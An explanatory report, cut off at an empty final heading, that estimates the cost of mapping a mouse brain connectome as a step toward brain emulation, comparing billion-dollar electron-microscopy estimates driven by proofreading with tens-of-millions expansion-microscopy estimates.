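# What it would cost to speed up brain emulation with philanthropic money

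## What a brain emulation needs and what makes up its price

A brain emulation is a computer model that matches a brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal causes of that behaviour at a chosen level of detail. Brains process information in neurons, cells that pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. The gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. Nearly every plan for an emulation includes making a connectome, a map of every neuron in a brain and the synapses that join them. Researchers have completed connectomes for several roundworms and a few fruit flies, but not for a mouse or a human.

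Most people in the field want to understand the brain or test treatments for its diseases. Some donors also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and hope that machines built like human brains would be easier to align with human values. These donors want to know how much sooner money could bring about an emulation. The published prices give little guidance as they stand, because those for a mouse connectome alone range from tens of millions of dollars to more than twenty billion. Knowing what the prices cover helps explain this range.

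### Emulation and simulation

The usual definitions go back to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They took the word from computer science, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level operations. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal dynamics that cause them. A footnote makes this exact. Suppose a system has a state x, which changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, and which produces outputs O by a rule g:

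x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if it follows the same rule of change, f, up to a relabelling of the states. Sandberg and Bostrom loosen this definition because brains probably have chaotic dynamics, which would make even two near-perfect copies diverge. They require only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original brain might have done, given its noise.

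The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make something up, because the diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

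The level of detail chosen for an emulation affects its cost a good deal. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract information processing down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their workshop, most participants chose a level between networks of spiking neurons and chemical concentrations inside small compartments of each cell. Choosing a level this way assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level the finer details stop affecting the larger behaviour. If no such level exists, they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible. If it exists but is finer than the workshop participants guessed, every scan has to capture more detail and will cost more.

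### The three things an emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues name three requirements: recordings of activity in a living brain, a map of its wiring, and a working model that combines them, preferably with a simulated body. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) gives the same list. The 2008 roadmap instead divided the work into scanning, translating the scan into software, and running the software. Recording has since become a separate requirement, largely because a wiring map leaves much unknown about how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires.

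Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would need a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. The hardest of these are the update rules, by which neurons and synapses change with experience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, similarly separates scanning from "functionalization", the work of turning a map into something that runs, and emulation needs both.

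The roadmap's levels of success reflect this. A complete scan is near the bottom and a database of the brain's parts is one level higher, but Sandberg and Bostrom count neither as an emulation. The lowest level they do count is a model that produces recognisable brain activity, such as the slow waves of sleep. Higher levels require the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, and then the memories and skills of one individual.

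### From tissue to map

Mapping starts with a dead brain. Technicians preserve its structure with chemicals and stain the tissue to make the outlines of cells visible.

Researchers then cut the brain into slices, typically 30 to 40 nanometres thick, and image them with electrons. This is electron microscopy (EM), the method behind nearly all existing connectomes. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) describes an automated system that collects about 4,000 slices a day, each roughly a square millimetre in area. That comes to 0.16 cubic millimetres of brain a day, so a single machine would need about eight and a half years for a mouse brain. Wider blades would shorten this. A slice that folds, tears or goes missing breaks the path of every fibre that ran through it.

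Next, the microscope records each slice as a mosaic of tiles, and the slices together form a volume made of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. Since the finest nerve fibres are tens of nanometres across, Collins and colleagues assume that tracing needs voxels of less than about 18 nanometres on each side. Expansion microscopy (ExM) reaches similar detail by swelling the tissue in a gel to about twenty times its original size, so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. ExM also allows molecular annotation, which uses labels to show where particular receptors, transmitters and other proteins are in the map, whereas EM shows shapes but very little chemistry.

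Software then aligns the tiles, corrects for warping, and joins them into one continuous volume. The next step, segmentation, automatically traces each neuron through the stack of images. It can mistakenly split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one. Correcting these errors is called proofreading, and so far people do most of it.

Small tracing error rates add up over long fibres. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives the example of a rate of 0.001 percent. A fibre that runs straight for one centimetre crosses 250,000 slices of 40 nanometres. If that rate applies at each slice, the fibre would have two or three errors on average, and only about one such fibre in twelve would have none. For one-millimetre fibres, about four in five would have none. Large brains have long fibres, so they need more correction per neuron, and they also have more neurons. One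 proposed solution is protein barcoding, which makes each neuron produce its own combination of protein tags so that its fragments can be matched. E11 Bio (2024) is developing it as a focused research organization (FRO), a time-limited non-profit set up to build one scientific tool or dataset.

### How much brain there is

The steps are much the same for every species, but the quantities differ. The last column of the table below gives the uncompressed size of the raw images at 10 nanometres per voxel side and two bytes per voxel.

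| Animal | Neurons | Volume (cubic mm) | Raw images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (whole body) | 300 | 0.002 | 4 terabytes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.0175 | 35 terabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million | 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes) |

Brain volume grows faster than neuron count from fly to mouse to human. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly but nearly 29,000 times the brain volume, so each mouse neuron comes with about 57 times as much tissue to image and trace through. The price per neuron in fly projects is therefore a poor guide to the price for mice. From mouse to human, volume grows 2,400-fold and neuron count only about 1,200-fold. Multiplying a mouse price by a thousand to estimate a human one is roughly right for correction but too low by more than half for imaging.

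### A budget formula

Most published estimates for a connectome fit one sum, whether or not their authors write it down:

**Cost of a map = E + (V ÷ r) × m + N × h × w + D**

- E is the equipment, chiefly microscopes.
- V is the brain's volume and r the volume that one microscope images in a year, so V ÷ r is the number of scope-years. A scope-year is one microscope running for one year. The yearly cost of running one machine is m.
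- N is the number of neurons, h the hours of correction per neuron, and w the hourly wage.
- D is data storage and computing.

A scope-year, a unit from the 2026 memo, is one microscope running for one year. It measures the amount of work, regardless of how fast the project goes. Twenty microscopes running for five years and a hundred running for one year both make a hundred scope-years, but the faster plan costs more in E.

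The cost and output of a scope-year depend on the microscope. Collins and colleagues compare a refitted electron microscope at Princeton, which costs about $500,000 and is projected to image 3.6 cubic millimetres a year, with a $4 million multi-beam instrument that imaged about 1.1 cubic millimetres a year in a study of human cortex. A mouse brain would take about 140 scope-years on the first and 440 on the second. To finish in five years, a project would need 28 of the cheaper machines, for $14 million, or 88 of the more expensive ones, for about $350 million. These sums exclude staff, cutting and upkeep, which by the memo's rule of thumb costs about as much as the purchase over three to five years. Even before any neurons are corrected, the choice of microscope alone can change an estimate of E by a factor of 25.

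The third term is the least certain. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* puts proofreading for the fly at 33 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 28 minutes per neuron, within the 20 to 30 minutes that Schons gives for flies in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The estimates for mice disagree. Schons says a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, while the 100,000 person-years in Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* work out at just under three hours per neuron. The higher figure probably describes large, complicated neurons and the lower one an average. At $50 an hour, proofreading a mouse brain would cost about $10 billion at three hours per neuron and $140 billion at 40 hours.

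The storage needed grows with the cube of the resolution. Collins and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain scanned with 18-nanometre voxels, at one byte each, would take up 86,000 terabytes and require about $940,000 of hard disks at 2023 prices. The settings in the table above would need nearly twelve times as much storage. The cost of computing has fallen faster than the cost of storage. Schons reports that processing a mouse scan on 1,000 graphics chips would have taken 226 years with 2022 methods and would take one to two years with 2025 methods.

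If a donor gave $1 billion for a whole connectome, that would be about $14 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons, or about 1.2 cents for each of a human's 86 billion. These amounts have to cover every term in the formula. If all of the money went on proofreaders at $50 an hour, it would buy 17 minutes of work per mouse neuron or less than one second per human neuron. Actual projects have cost far more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, in 2025 money, and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $70 million and a human one $86 billion. A human connectome for $1 billion would therefore require proofreading without any people, as well as very cheap imaging and storage.

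### The first brain and the next one

Once a project has bought its microscopes and debugged its methods, it can map a second brain for much less than the first. The cost of mapping each additional brain is called the marginal cost. In his guide, Schons estimates the up-front spending for mouse connectomes at $150–250 million and the marginal cost at $30–90 million, assuming proofreading shrinks to a minimum. If F is the up-front spending and M is the marginal cost, the average cost per brain for n brains is F ÷ n + M.

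He also writes that mouse connectomes could cost less than $50 million each in a project that produces several. His ranges allow this only near their low end. With F at $150 million and M at $30 million, the average falls below $50 million at the eighth brain. With M at $60 million, the middle of his range, the average stays above $50 million however many brains are mapped. For a donor who wants only one mouse connectome, the relevant figure is the cost of the first, which he puts at $200–300 million.

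### The price of a map and the price of an emulation

The formula above covers only a map. An emulation also needs recordings, experiments to establish the update rules, modelling work, and computers to run the result. For an insect-sized brain, Schons budgets about $1 million for one annotated connectome and about $100 million for an emulation, much of which would go towards mapping and recording roughly fifty animals.

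Published figures often mix the two. In his 2026 essay, Schons gives about a hundred billion dollars for a first human connectome and, a few paragraphs later, tens of billions for a first human emulation, even though the emulation would include a connectome. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the connectome figure uses today's prices for microscopes and storage, while the emulation figure is a guess about the late 2040s that he says could easily be off by a factor of ten.

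The distinction also affects what a donation can speed up. Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra funding to work well where the bottleneck is scanning capacity or computer power, because a funder can buy more of either, and much less well where it is an understanding of how neurons work. Nearly everything in the formula is something a funder can buy more of, but much of what it takes to turn a finished map into an emulation depends on understanding neurons better.

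## The estimate of billions: mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes

The highest published cost estimates for a mouse connectome are based on scaling up methods that laboratories already use, which is the best reason to take an estimate of billions seriously. Every whole-brain connectome so far, from the roundworm's to the fruit fly's, came from electron microscopes, so people in the field have paid for every step of the work at least once. The cheaper methods have traced only small pieces of mouse tissue, and their cost estimates depend on steps that nobody has run at scale.

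Later authors usually cite figures from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British medical charity. These add up to roughly $8–22 billion to map one mouse brain, and nearly all of that would pay people to correct the software's mistakes.

### How electron microscopes show a synapse

Ordinary light microscopes blur anything much smaller than the wavelength of light, and the gap at a synapse is far smaller than that. Electrons have much shorter wavelengths, but brain tissue barely deflects them, so technicians first soak the tissue in heavy metals. The main one, osmium, binds to the fatty membranes that enclose cells, so the membranes appear dark in the image and the insides of the cells appear pale. Because osmium marks all membranes alike, the image includes every neuron, but software can tell a neuron from its neighbour only by following outlines.

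Technicians then set the tissue in resin and slice it with a diamond knife. For MICrONS, a project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, researchers cut about 28,000 slices (Zimmer 2025, The New York Times), which makes each slice about 36 nanometres thick.

Laboratories image these slices with two kinds of electron microscope. A transmission microscope sends electrons through the slice to a camera, which records a whole tile at once. A scanning microscope sweeps a narrow beam across the surface and builds up the tile point by point. This is slow with one beam, so multi-beam versions sweep dozens side by side.

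In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) cite 0.3 billion pixels a second as the fastest imaging rate they found in the literature. They calculate that an array of four microscopes could image a cubic millimetre in five weeks. Imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take about 40 of these microscopes. This is more than the 28 implied by Collins and colleagues' projection, but at the price of the Princeton microscope, all 40 would cost only about $20 million.

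### What nobody has done with a whole mouse brain

A funder can speed up imaging by buying more microscopes, but problems with staining and cutting are harder to fix with money. *The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020), a commentary by 25 scientists arguing for mapping a mouse brain, listed both among the problems still to solve. According to the commentary, a project would have to stain nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly with osmium, then slice and image it without losing any.

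Staining a whole mouse brain evenly is difficult because the metal enters from the surface. The time a chemical takes to diffuse into a block grows with the square of the block's width. A mouse brain has the volume of a cube about eight millimetres wide, so it needs about 60 times as long as the one-millimetre block from MICrONS. Meanwhile, the outer layers can take up too much metal while the centre still has too little. Too little metal leaves the membranes faint, which makes software more likely to merge neighbouring neurons.

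Cutting gets harder because the slices are larger and more numerous. One centimetre of brain cut at the MICrONS thickness makes about 280,000 slices. If technicians lost one in a thousand, a fibre running the whole centimetre would have 280 gaps. Laboratories that keep their slices can image one again if the first image is blurred, but they can't recover a slice that the knife has destroyed.

The Allen Institute in Seattle leads one of the main efforts on both problems. In the grant abstract that NIH published, its team promises to standardise a staining protocol for the whole mouse brain and to automate the cutting, so neither had been done when the project began in 2023. The Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* (2025) quotes a researcher as saying that the team could already show a centimetre-sized section of a mouse hemisphere imaged at the MICrONS resolution.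 This is good evidence that the staining and the microscopes work on large slices, but it doesn't show that the team can produce an unbroken series of them. Forrest Collman, who leads the Allen project, told CNN in 2025, in a story KION carried, that mapping a whole mouse brain was not yet feasible but that he hoped it would be in three or four years.

### Wellcome's estimate line by line

*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts a cost breakdown from Wellcome's report. Payne works at E11 Bio, which is developing a rival method and has some interest in making electron microscopy look expensive. But Wellcome's own summary supports his main point that manual proofreading would take more time and money than any other step.

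| Stage | Cost | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 5 years | 1–4% |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million ($400 million a year) | 2 years | 4–10% |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years | 86–95% |
| Total | $8.1–22.1 billion | 14–22 years if run in sequence | |

Wellcome recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. To meet it, a project would have to overlap the stages or find a way to do much less proofreading.

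The imaging estimate of $300 million, or $600,000 per cubic millimetre, is the firmest. Microscopes like Princeton's would leave most of that money for staff, tissue cutting and upkeep. But the estimate would be too low for the multi-beam instruments that Collins and colleagues describe, because the machines alone would cost about $350 million.

It also fits the earlier figure from Abbott and colleagues, who expected the whole project to cost "hundreds of millions of dollars". Their list of hurdles includes scaling up the computing but not paying people to correct the results. So the increase from hundreds of millions in 2020 to billions in 2023 comes almost entirely from the cost of proofreading, not from a disagreement about microscopes.

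The segmentation estimate is probably out of date. Schons reports a drop in processing time between 2022 and 2025 that, if renting a graphics chip costs $2 an hour, would cut the cost of segmentation from about $4 billion to $18–35 million. Payne separately expected newer methods to cut Wellcome's figure by a factor of 10 to 100, to $8–80 million. But even if segmentation were free, the total would fall by no more than a tenth.

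The cost of proofreading matters most, and published estimates of it differ. Payne gives both $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would be $14–30 billion, and a total of $7–21 billion. The lower range is more likely to be right, because Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, which also relies on Wellcome, gives about $10 billion and 15 years for the entire map.

The discrepancy in labour is larger. Wellcome's summary puts it at about 100,000 person-years, while Mineault and colleagues take 300,000 to a million from the same report. Dividing $7–21 billion by 100,000 gives $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, which is plausible for pay and overheads in a rich country. Dividing $7 billion by 300,000 gives about $23,000, and dividing $21 billion by a million gives $21,000. These results are close enough to suggest that Wellcome's cost estimate is based on the larger labour figures and low wages.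 At $50 an hour, a million person-years would cost $100 billion. The uncertainty is therefore wider than the threefold range in the table, mostly at the high end.

The table also leaves out storage. Payne, citing Wellcome, puts the cost of keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud at more than $1 billion. A million terabytes of bare hard disks would cost only about $11 million at the price Collins and colleagues use, but that excludes the machines, power and staff to run them. Payne would rather compress the images as they arrive and discard the originals. That would save most of the money, but nobody could later use better software to analyze the lost detail.

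All of these estimates assume the methods of 2023. Wellcome presents the 100,000 person-years as what proofreading "might take today" and recommends reducing that labor before anyone attempts the full map. The billions are best read as the cost of starting without better automatic correction, and are a poor guide to what a mouse connectome will cost in the 2030s.

Wellcome also expects only a handful of centres to image a whole mouse brain, while many more groups could share the software work that follows. A funder could therefore pay a few hundred million dollars for the images alone and leave the correction until it is cheaper. Someone would also have to pay to store the images in the meantime.

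### What MICrONS and BRAIN CONNECTS have cost

MICrONS is the best check on these figures, because it used mouse tissue and its teams carried out every stage. Scientists at the Allen Institute, Princeton and Baylor College of Medicine recorded neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. Zimmer reports that they charted 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, and that the project cost about $100 million.

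Slicing the tissue took only 12 straight days, with teams working 12-hour shifts, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025), while the whole project took about 150 scientists some seven years. When the results came out in April 2025, people had proofread a major portion of the map but were still working on the rest, Princeton University (2025) reported.

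Multiplying $100 million by 500 gives $50 billion for a mouse brain, more than twice the top of Wellcome's range, but this overstates the cost. The $100 million also paid for inventing much of the software, which wouldn't need to be done again, and for recordings, which a plain wiring map doesn't need. Wellcome's rates imply that proofreading each cubic millimetre would cost $14–42 million. This is consistent with the project having spent $100 million in total with proofreading still to do, but that total can't confirm it.

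The next round of projects is much cheaper per cubic millimetre. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme to develop ways of mapping whole brains. It grew partly out of MICrONS, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*, and eventually aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain. NINDS, the NIH's neurology institute, announced 11 grants worth about $150 million over five years. Five are for mapping the mouse brain with electron microscopes, three use DNA sequencing to trace neurons, and three are for imaging human and monkey brains. Even if the five mouse projects had received all the money, it would have covered half of Wellcome's estimate for imaging.

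The largest budget that NIH's partners have described is $33 million over five years, for a Harvard-led project to map 10 to 15 cubic millimetres in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory (Januszewski, 2023, *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain*). That is 2 to 3 percent of the mouse brain and would produce about 25,000 terabytes of data. The budget works out to $2–3 million per cubic millimetre, compared with $100 million for MICrONS. At that rate, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.7 billion.

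This comparison is too favourable, however. The $33 million excludes the computing that Google contributes without payment from NIH. At Wellcome's rates, proofreading just 10 cubic millimetres would cost $140–420 million, at least four times the whole budget, so the Harvard team must either leave most neurons uncorrected or get software to do nearly all the correcting. Its budget is good evidence that imaging has become cheaper, but much weaker evidence of what a finished map would cost.

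### Where the mouse projects stand in 2026

NIH planned BRAIN CONNECTS as a ten-year programme. Researchers would develop the methods in the first five years, to 2028, and use them to map whole brains in a five-year follow-on, to 2033. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* (2026), a call for proposals from May, keeps to this plan. It offers about $10 million in its first year for three to six new projects. These can start in April 2027 at the earliest and last up to three years, so some of the development work will probably run past 2028. The follow-on is still only expected, and the call commits no money to it.

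The Allen Institute's project received $5.6 million in 2024, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* grant record, and is due to end in August 2028. The Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* lists two main targets: a 10-cubic-millimetre piece in fine detail and an entire hemisphere at a resolution of 120 nanometres. The hemisphere scan will be a serious test of staining and cutting at nearly the full scale. It won't produce a connectome, because 120 nanometres is several times too coarse to trace the thinnest fibres.

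Harvard's work has been less secure. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two of its BRAIN CONNECTS grants as part of a wider withdrawal of federal money from the university. The grants had provided more than $4 million the year before, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* (2025). Harvard and Princeton were already building new microscopes for the project. Sebastian Seung, one of the collaborators, hoped for funding from the university but expected it to last only a limited time. By June 2026 Find Trial's *Center creating ultra-detailed mouse brain wiring maps* listed the main grant as active again. That site only repackages official records, so the listing is weak evidence that the team is receiving the money, and it does not show how much of the hippocampus they have mapped.

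In Britain, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge has a programme whose title includes the phrase "to the mouse and beyond". The LMB requested £15.2 million for equipment, according to Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024). The main purchase is the country's first multi-beam scanning electron microscope. The UKRI entry under the same title lists four aims. Only one involves mice, and it is limited to areas beneath the cortex that link sensation to movement. The others concern insects and the general layout of vertebrate brains. LMB researchers have also continued to work on flies. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that one of them is joint first author of the first connectome of a complete central nervous system, from a male fly.

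None of these projects has the money to map a whole mouse brain, and the expected start date has been slipping. In 2021 John Ngai, then director of the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, said the start was at least five years away, according to the Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome Part 2* (2021). Five years later, the NIH's schedule has it starting in 2028 or later. Some of the people best placed to do the work have also moved on to other projects. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the fruit fly connectome, co-wrote a 2020 argument for a mouse connectome. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), he now leads a $19 million effort to make electron microscopy available for smaller, comparative studies and is not looking for another "Mount Everest" to map.

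## The estimate of tens of millions: expansion microscopy

The lowest published cost estimates for a mouse connectome range from $10 million to about $100 million. They are based on expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until its synapses are big enough to see with a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. In 2025 a team from Austria and Google showed that this works on a tiny piece of mouse cortex. If the method scales up, a few million dollars' worth of microscopes should be enough to image a whole mouse brain. But the total cost depends mostly on proofreading, and the low estimates all assume that almost none will be needed.

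### How a gel makes synapses visible

A light microscope can't separate two points less than about 200 to 300 nanometres apart, and in depth its limit is nearer 1,000. The gap at a synapse is about 20 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets round the limit by swelling the tissue, which moves the points apart. If the tissue swells evenly to 16 times its length in every direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, and a good light microscope can resolve them.

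Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, describe a recipe that preserves tissue well enough to trace all the neurons in it. It has six steps:

1. Pump a fixative through the mouse's blood vessels. It contains acrylamide, which gives the proteins chemical handles that will later bond with the gel.
2. Cut the brain into sections 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick and soak them in epoxides, which add more handles and hold the proteins in place.
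3. Soak the sections in the gel's ingredients, mainly acrylamide and sodium acrylate, and keep them at 37°C for two hours. The ingredients link up into a mesh that runs all through the tissue, with the proteins tied to it.
4. Heat the gel in detergent at 95°C for 100 minutes. This breaks the bonds that hold the tissue together, so that the proteins can move with the mesh.
5. Put the gel in pure water. The sodium washes out and leaves negative charges along the mesh, which push one another apart. The gel swells to about four times its length.
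6. Form a second gel that doesn't swell, to stop the first from shrinking back, and then a third that does. In water, the whole block swells about fourfold again.

Two rounds of fourfold expansion should enlarge tissue 16-fold, and the team measured 15.4-fold on average. A single round isn't enough, because expanding tissue four- or fivefold only lowers the resolution limit to about 70 nanometres, according to the review *Nanoscale Imaging of Biological Tissues*. Another method, which Collins and colleagues use in their calculations, reaches 24-fold. Since volume grows with the cube of length, a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would fill two litres at 16-fold and seven litres at 24-fold.

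A fluorescent dye that sticks to all proteins then makes the insides of cells glow and leaves the narrow spaces between them dim, so tracing software can follow the cells' edges. Swollen tissue is mostly water, which makes it transparent, so a microscope can image it layer by layer without anyone cutting it into ultrathin slices. Antibodies carrying dyes of other colours can mark particular proteins in the same tissue.

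### The LICONN experiment

Tavakoli and colleagues named their method LICONN, for light-microscopy-based connectomics. Their main test used a slab of mouse cortex measuring 396 by 109 by 22 micrometres, or about 0.001 cubic millimetres. They imaged it as 132 overlapping tiles in six and a half hours, using a standard spinning-disk confocal microscope, which scans about 300 points of light across the sample at once. The effective resolution was about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth.

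To find out whether people could follow neurons in such images, the team used mice in which a few neurons make a green fluorescent protein. Two tracers, who couldn't see the green signal, followed 37 stretches of axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, totalling 880 micrometres. When the team compared the paths the tracers agreed on with the green signal, only one was wrong. That is about 1.1 errors per millimetre, but one error is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The test also doesn't show how well people would trace an axon several centimetres long, where the same rate would mean dozens of errors.

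The tracers did a little worse on spines, the tiny knobs on a neuron's input branches where most excitatory synapses sit. They found 259 of 289 spines.

The team tried automatic tracing on a smaller block from the hippocampus, using Google's flood-filling networks, which laboratories had already applied to electron microscope images. The software correctly reproduced 92.8 percent of the short links along hand-traced paths, which the team considers comparable to the best results from electron microscopy. It wrongly split fibres 31 times along the test paths but never merged two axons or two dendrites (the input branches). This was a fairly easy test because the team trained and tested the software within the same block.

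People then corrected the whole block by hand, and the score rose only to 95.6 percent. Most of the remaining error came from the 8 percent of spines that the software hadn't marked at all. A spine usually carries one excitatory synapse, so a map that left out these spines would lack a similar share of each neuron's excitatory inputs.

The team used antibodies to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones directly. They could also see gap junctions, the channels through which cells exchange electrical signals without a synapse, but they looked for these only in support cells called astrocytes.

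The method could make cutting much easier too. The microscope's lens can focus only 0.6 millimetres into the gel, so to go deeper the team imaged one layer, shaved most of it off with a vibrating blade, and imaged the next. They cut inside the layer they had already imaged, so no fibre was lost between layers. In twelve rounds they got through 205 micrometres of the original tissue. At that rate, one centimetre of brain would need about 600 rounds, while an electron microscope would need 250,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick.

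That only covers cutting after expansion. The team started from sections usually 50 micrometres thick and at most 300, and each cut between sections destroys a little tissue. A few months before the final version of the LICONN paper came out, Collins and colleagues wrote that there was no proper method for sectioning tissue before or after expansion. LICONN has since provided a way to section small gels after expansion. Nobody has followed every fibre from one section of a brain to the next, and a project would have to do that 33 times to cross a centimetre in 300-micrometre sections.

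### Imaging a whole mouse brain

A microscope running nonstop at the speed of the LICONN experiment would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres of brain a year, so a mouse brain would take about 370 microscope-years. That is slightly less than the 440 for the multi-beam electron microscope but far more than the 140 for Princeton's refitted machines.

At LICONN's resolution, a mouse brain contains about 200 quadrillion voxels however much the tissue is expanded, so the imaging time depends on how many voxels a microscope can record per second. The LICONN team recorded 17 million per second, including the time spent moving between tiles, and hadn't tried to optimise for speed.

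Faster light microscopes already exist. *Expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy for nanoscale imaging of centimeter-scale tissues* (Glaser, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ExA-SPIM that records up to 946 million voxels a second. It is a light-sheet microscope: a laser lights up a thin plane of the sample from the side while a camera photographs the whole plane at once. The team, mostly from the Allen Institute, built it around a lens and a 151-megapixel camera made for inspecting electronics such as flat-panel displays. The lens has a field of view of about one square centimetre and can focus through 35 millimetres of water or gel.

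ExA-SPIM is 56 times as fast as the LICONN microscope. Nobody has yet combined that speed with images as sharp as LICONN's, but doing so would cut the 370 scope-years to about 7.

The obstacle is ExA-SPIM's resolution, which is about 1.5 micrometres across and 3 in depth. In tissue swollen 16-fold, this would correspond to 94 and 188 nanometres, which is four or five times too coarse. Matching LICONN's 20 nanometres with the present lens would require swelling the tissue 75-fold. Glaser and colleagues have imaged entire mouse brains in as little as 24 hours, but they swelled them only threefold and labelled only a sparse set of neurons. At that resolution, a person can follow a few glowing axons across a dark background, but the axons would blur together if every neuron glowed.

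Glaser and colleagues expect a forthcoming, sharper lens to resolve 50 to 150 nanometres laterally in tissue expanded 3- to 12-fold. If it worked equally well at 24-fold expansion, it would resolve about 25 nanometres laterally, close to LICONN's figure, although the resolution in depth would probably be worse.

Even then, the microscope might have to run more slowly, because expansion spreads the dye through a larger volume. The same dye is 512 times more dilute at 24-fold expansion than at threefold. ExA-SPIM's present lens also gathers only about a fourteenth as much light as the LICONN lens, though the new lens will gather 2.7 times as much as the present one. But a stain that marks all proteins starts out brighter than one that marks a single protein, and Glaser and colleagues think the tissue could tolerate stronger lasers. They also point to a new camera sensor that can record three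 billion voxels a second. If the camera needed ten times as long for each image, a mouse brain would take about 70 scope-years instead of 7, which is still half of what Princeton's electron microscopes would need.

### How the microscopes compare on price

Collins and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by calculating what published light-sheet microscopes could do with published expansion methods. One of the three authors, Todd Huffman, works at E11 Bio. The table gives their figures, and the last column, calculated from them, shows how many microscopes a project would need to finish a mouse brain in five years.

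| Imaging method | Scope-years for a mouse brain | Price per microscope | Microscopes for a five-year scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted electron microscope (Princeton) | 140 | $500,000 | 28 ($14 million) |
| 24-fold expansion, 2019 light-sheet design | 227 | $120,000 | 46 ($5.5 million) |
| 24-fold expansion, faster 2024 version | 155 | $104,000 | 31 ($3.2 million) |
| 4.5-fold expansion, lattice light sheet | 4.7 | $300,000 | 1 ($0.3 million) |

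The bottom row looks best by far. Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million of these microscopes could image a mouse brain in five days, compared with about eight months for $100 million of Princeton's. The row is based on an experiment in which researchers imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that handles smell, in ten days. A lattice light sheet microscope gives fine detail but can only image close to the surface, so the researchers used a gel that breaks down under ultraviolet light and dissolved each layer after imaging it.

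They had expanded the tissue only twofold, however, which was enough to trace axons but not all the dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold expansion would be enough, because it would shrink the voxels to about 12 nanometres across. But smaller voxels don't improve a microscope's resolution. Even if the microscope reaches light's 200-nanometre resolution limit, 4.5-fold expansion gives a resolution of 44 nanometres, less than half as fine as LICONN's. Collins and colleagues call their figures best cases because they had to use voxel size in place of resolution.

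Reaching 20 nanometres would require at least tenfold expansion. The tissue would then have 11 times the volume, and the scan would take about 52 scope-years if the microscope kept the same voxel spacing. A five-year project would need 11 microscopes, which would cost $3.3 million. Imaging would therefore still be cheap after this correction, although the most striking number in the argument for it no longer holds.

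Light microscopes also save money on facilities. According to Asimov Press, fitting out a vibration-free room with a steady temperature for an electron microscope can cost $100,000 to $1 million. Storage is no cheaper, because at the same resolution a light microscope has to record as many voxels as an electron microscope.

Replacing Princeton's machines with light microscopes would save only perhaps $10 million on equipment, so almost all of the difference between billions and tens of millions has to come from proofreading. Expansion helps with proofreading mainly by letting researchers add protein barcodes to the images, since barcodes need many colours and electron microscope images have none.

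### What the low prices include

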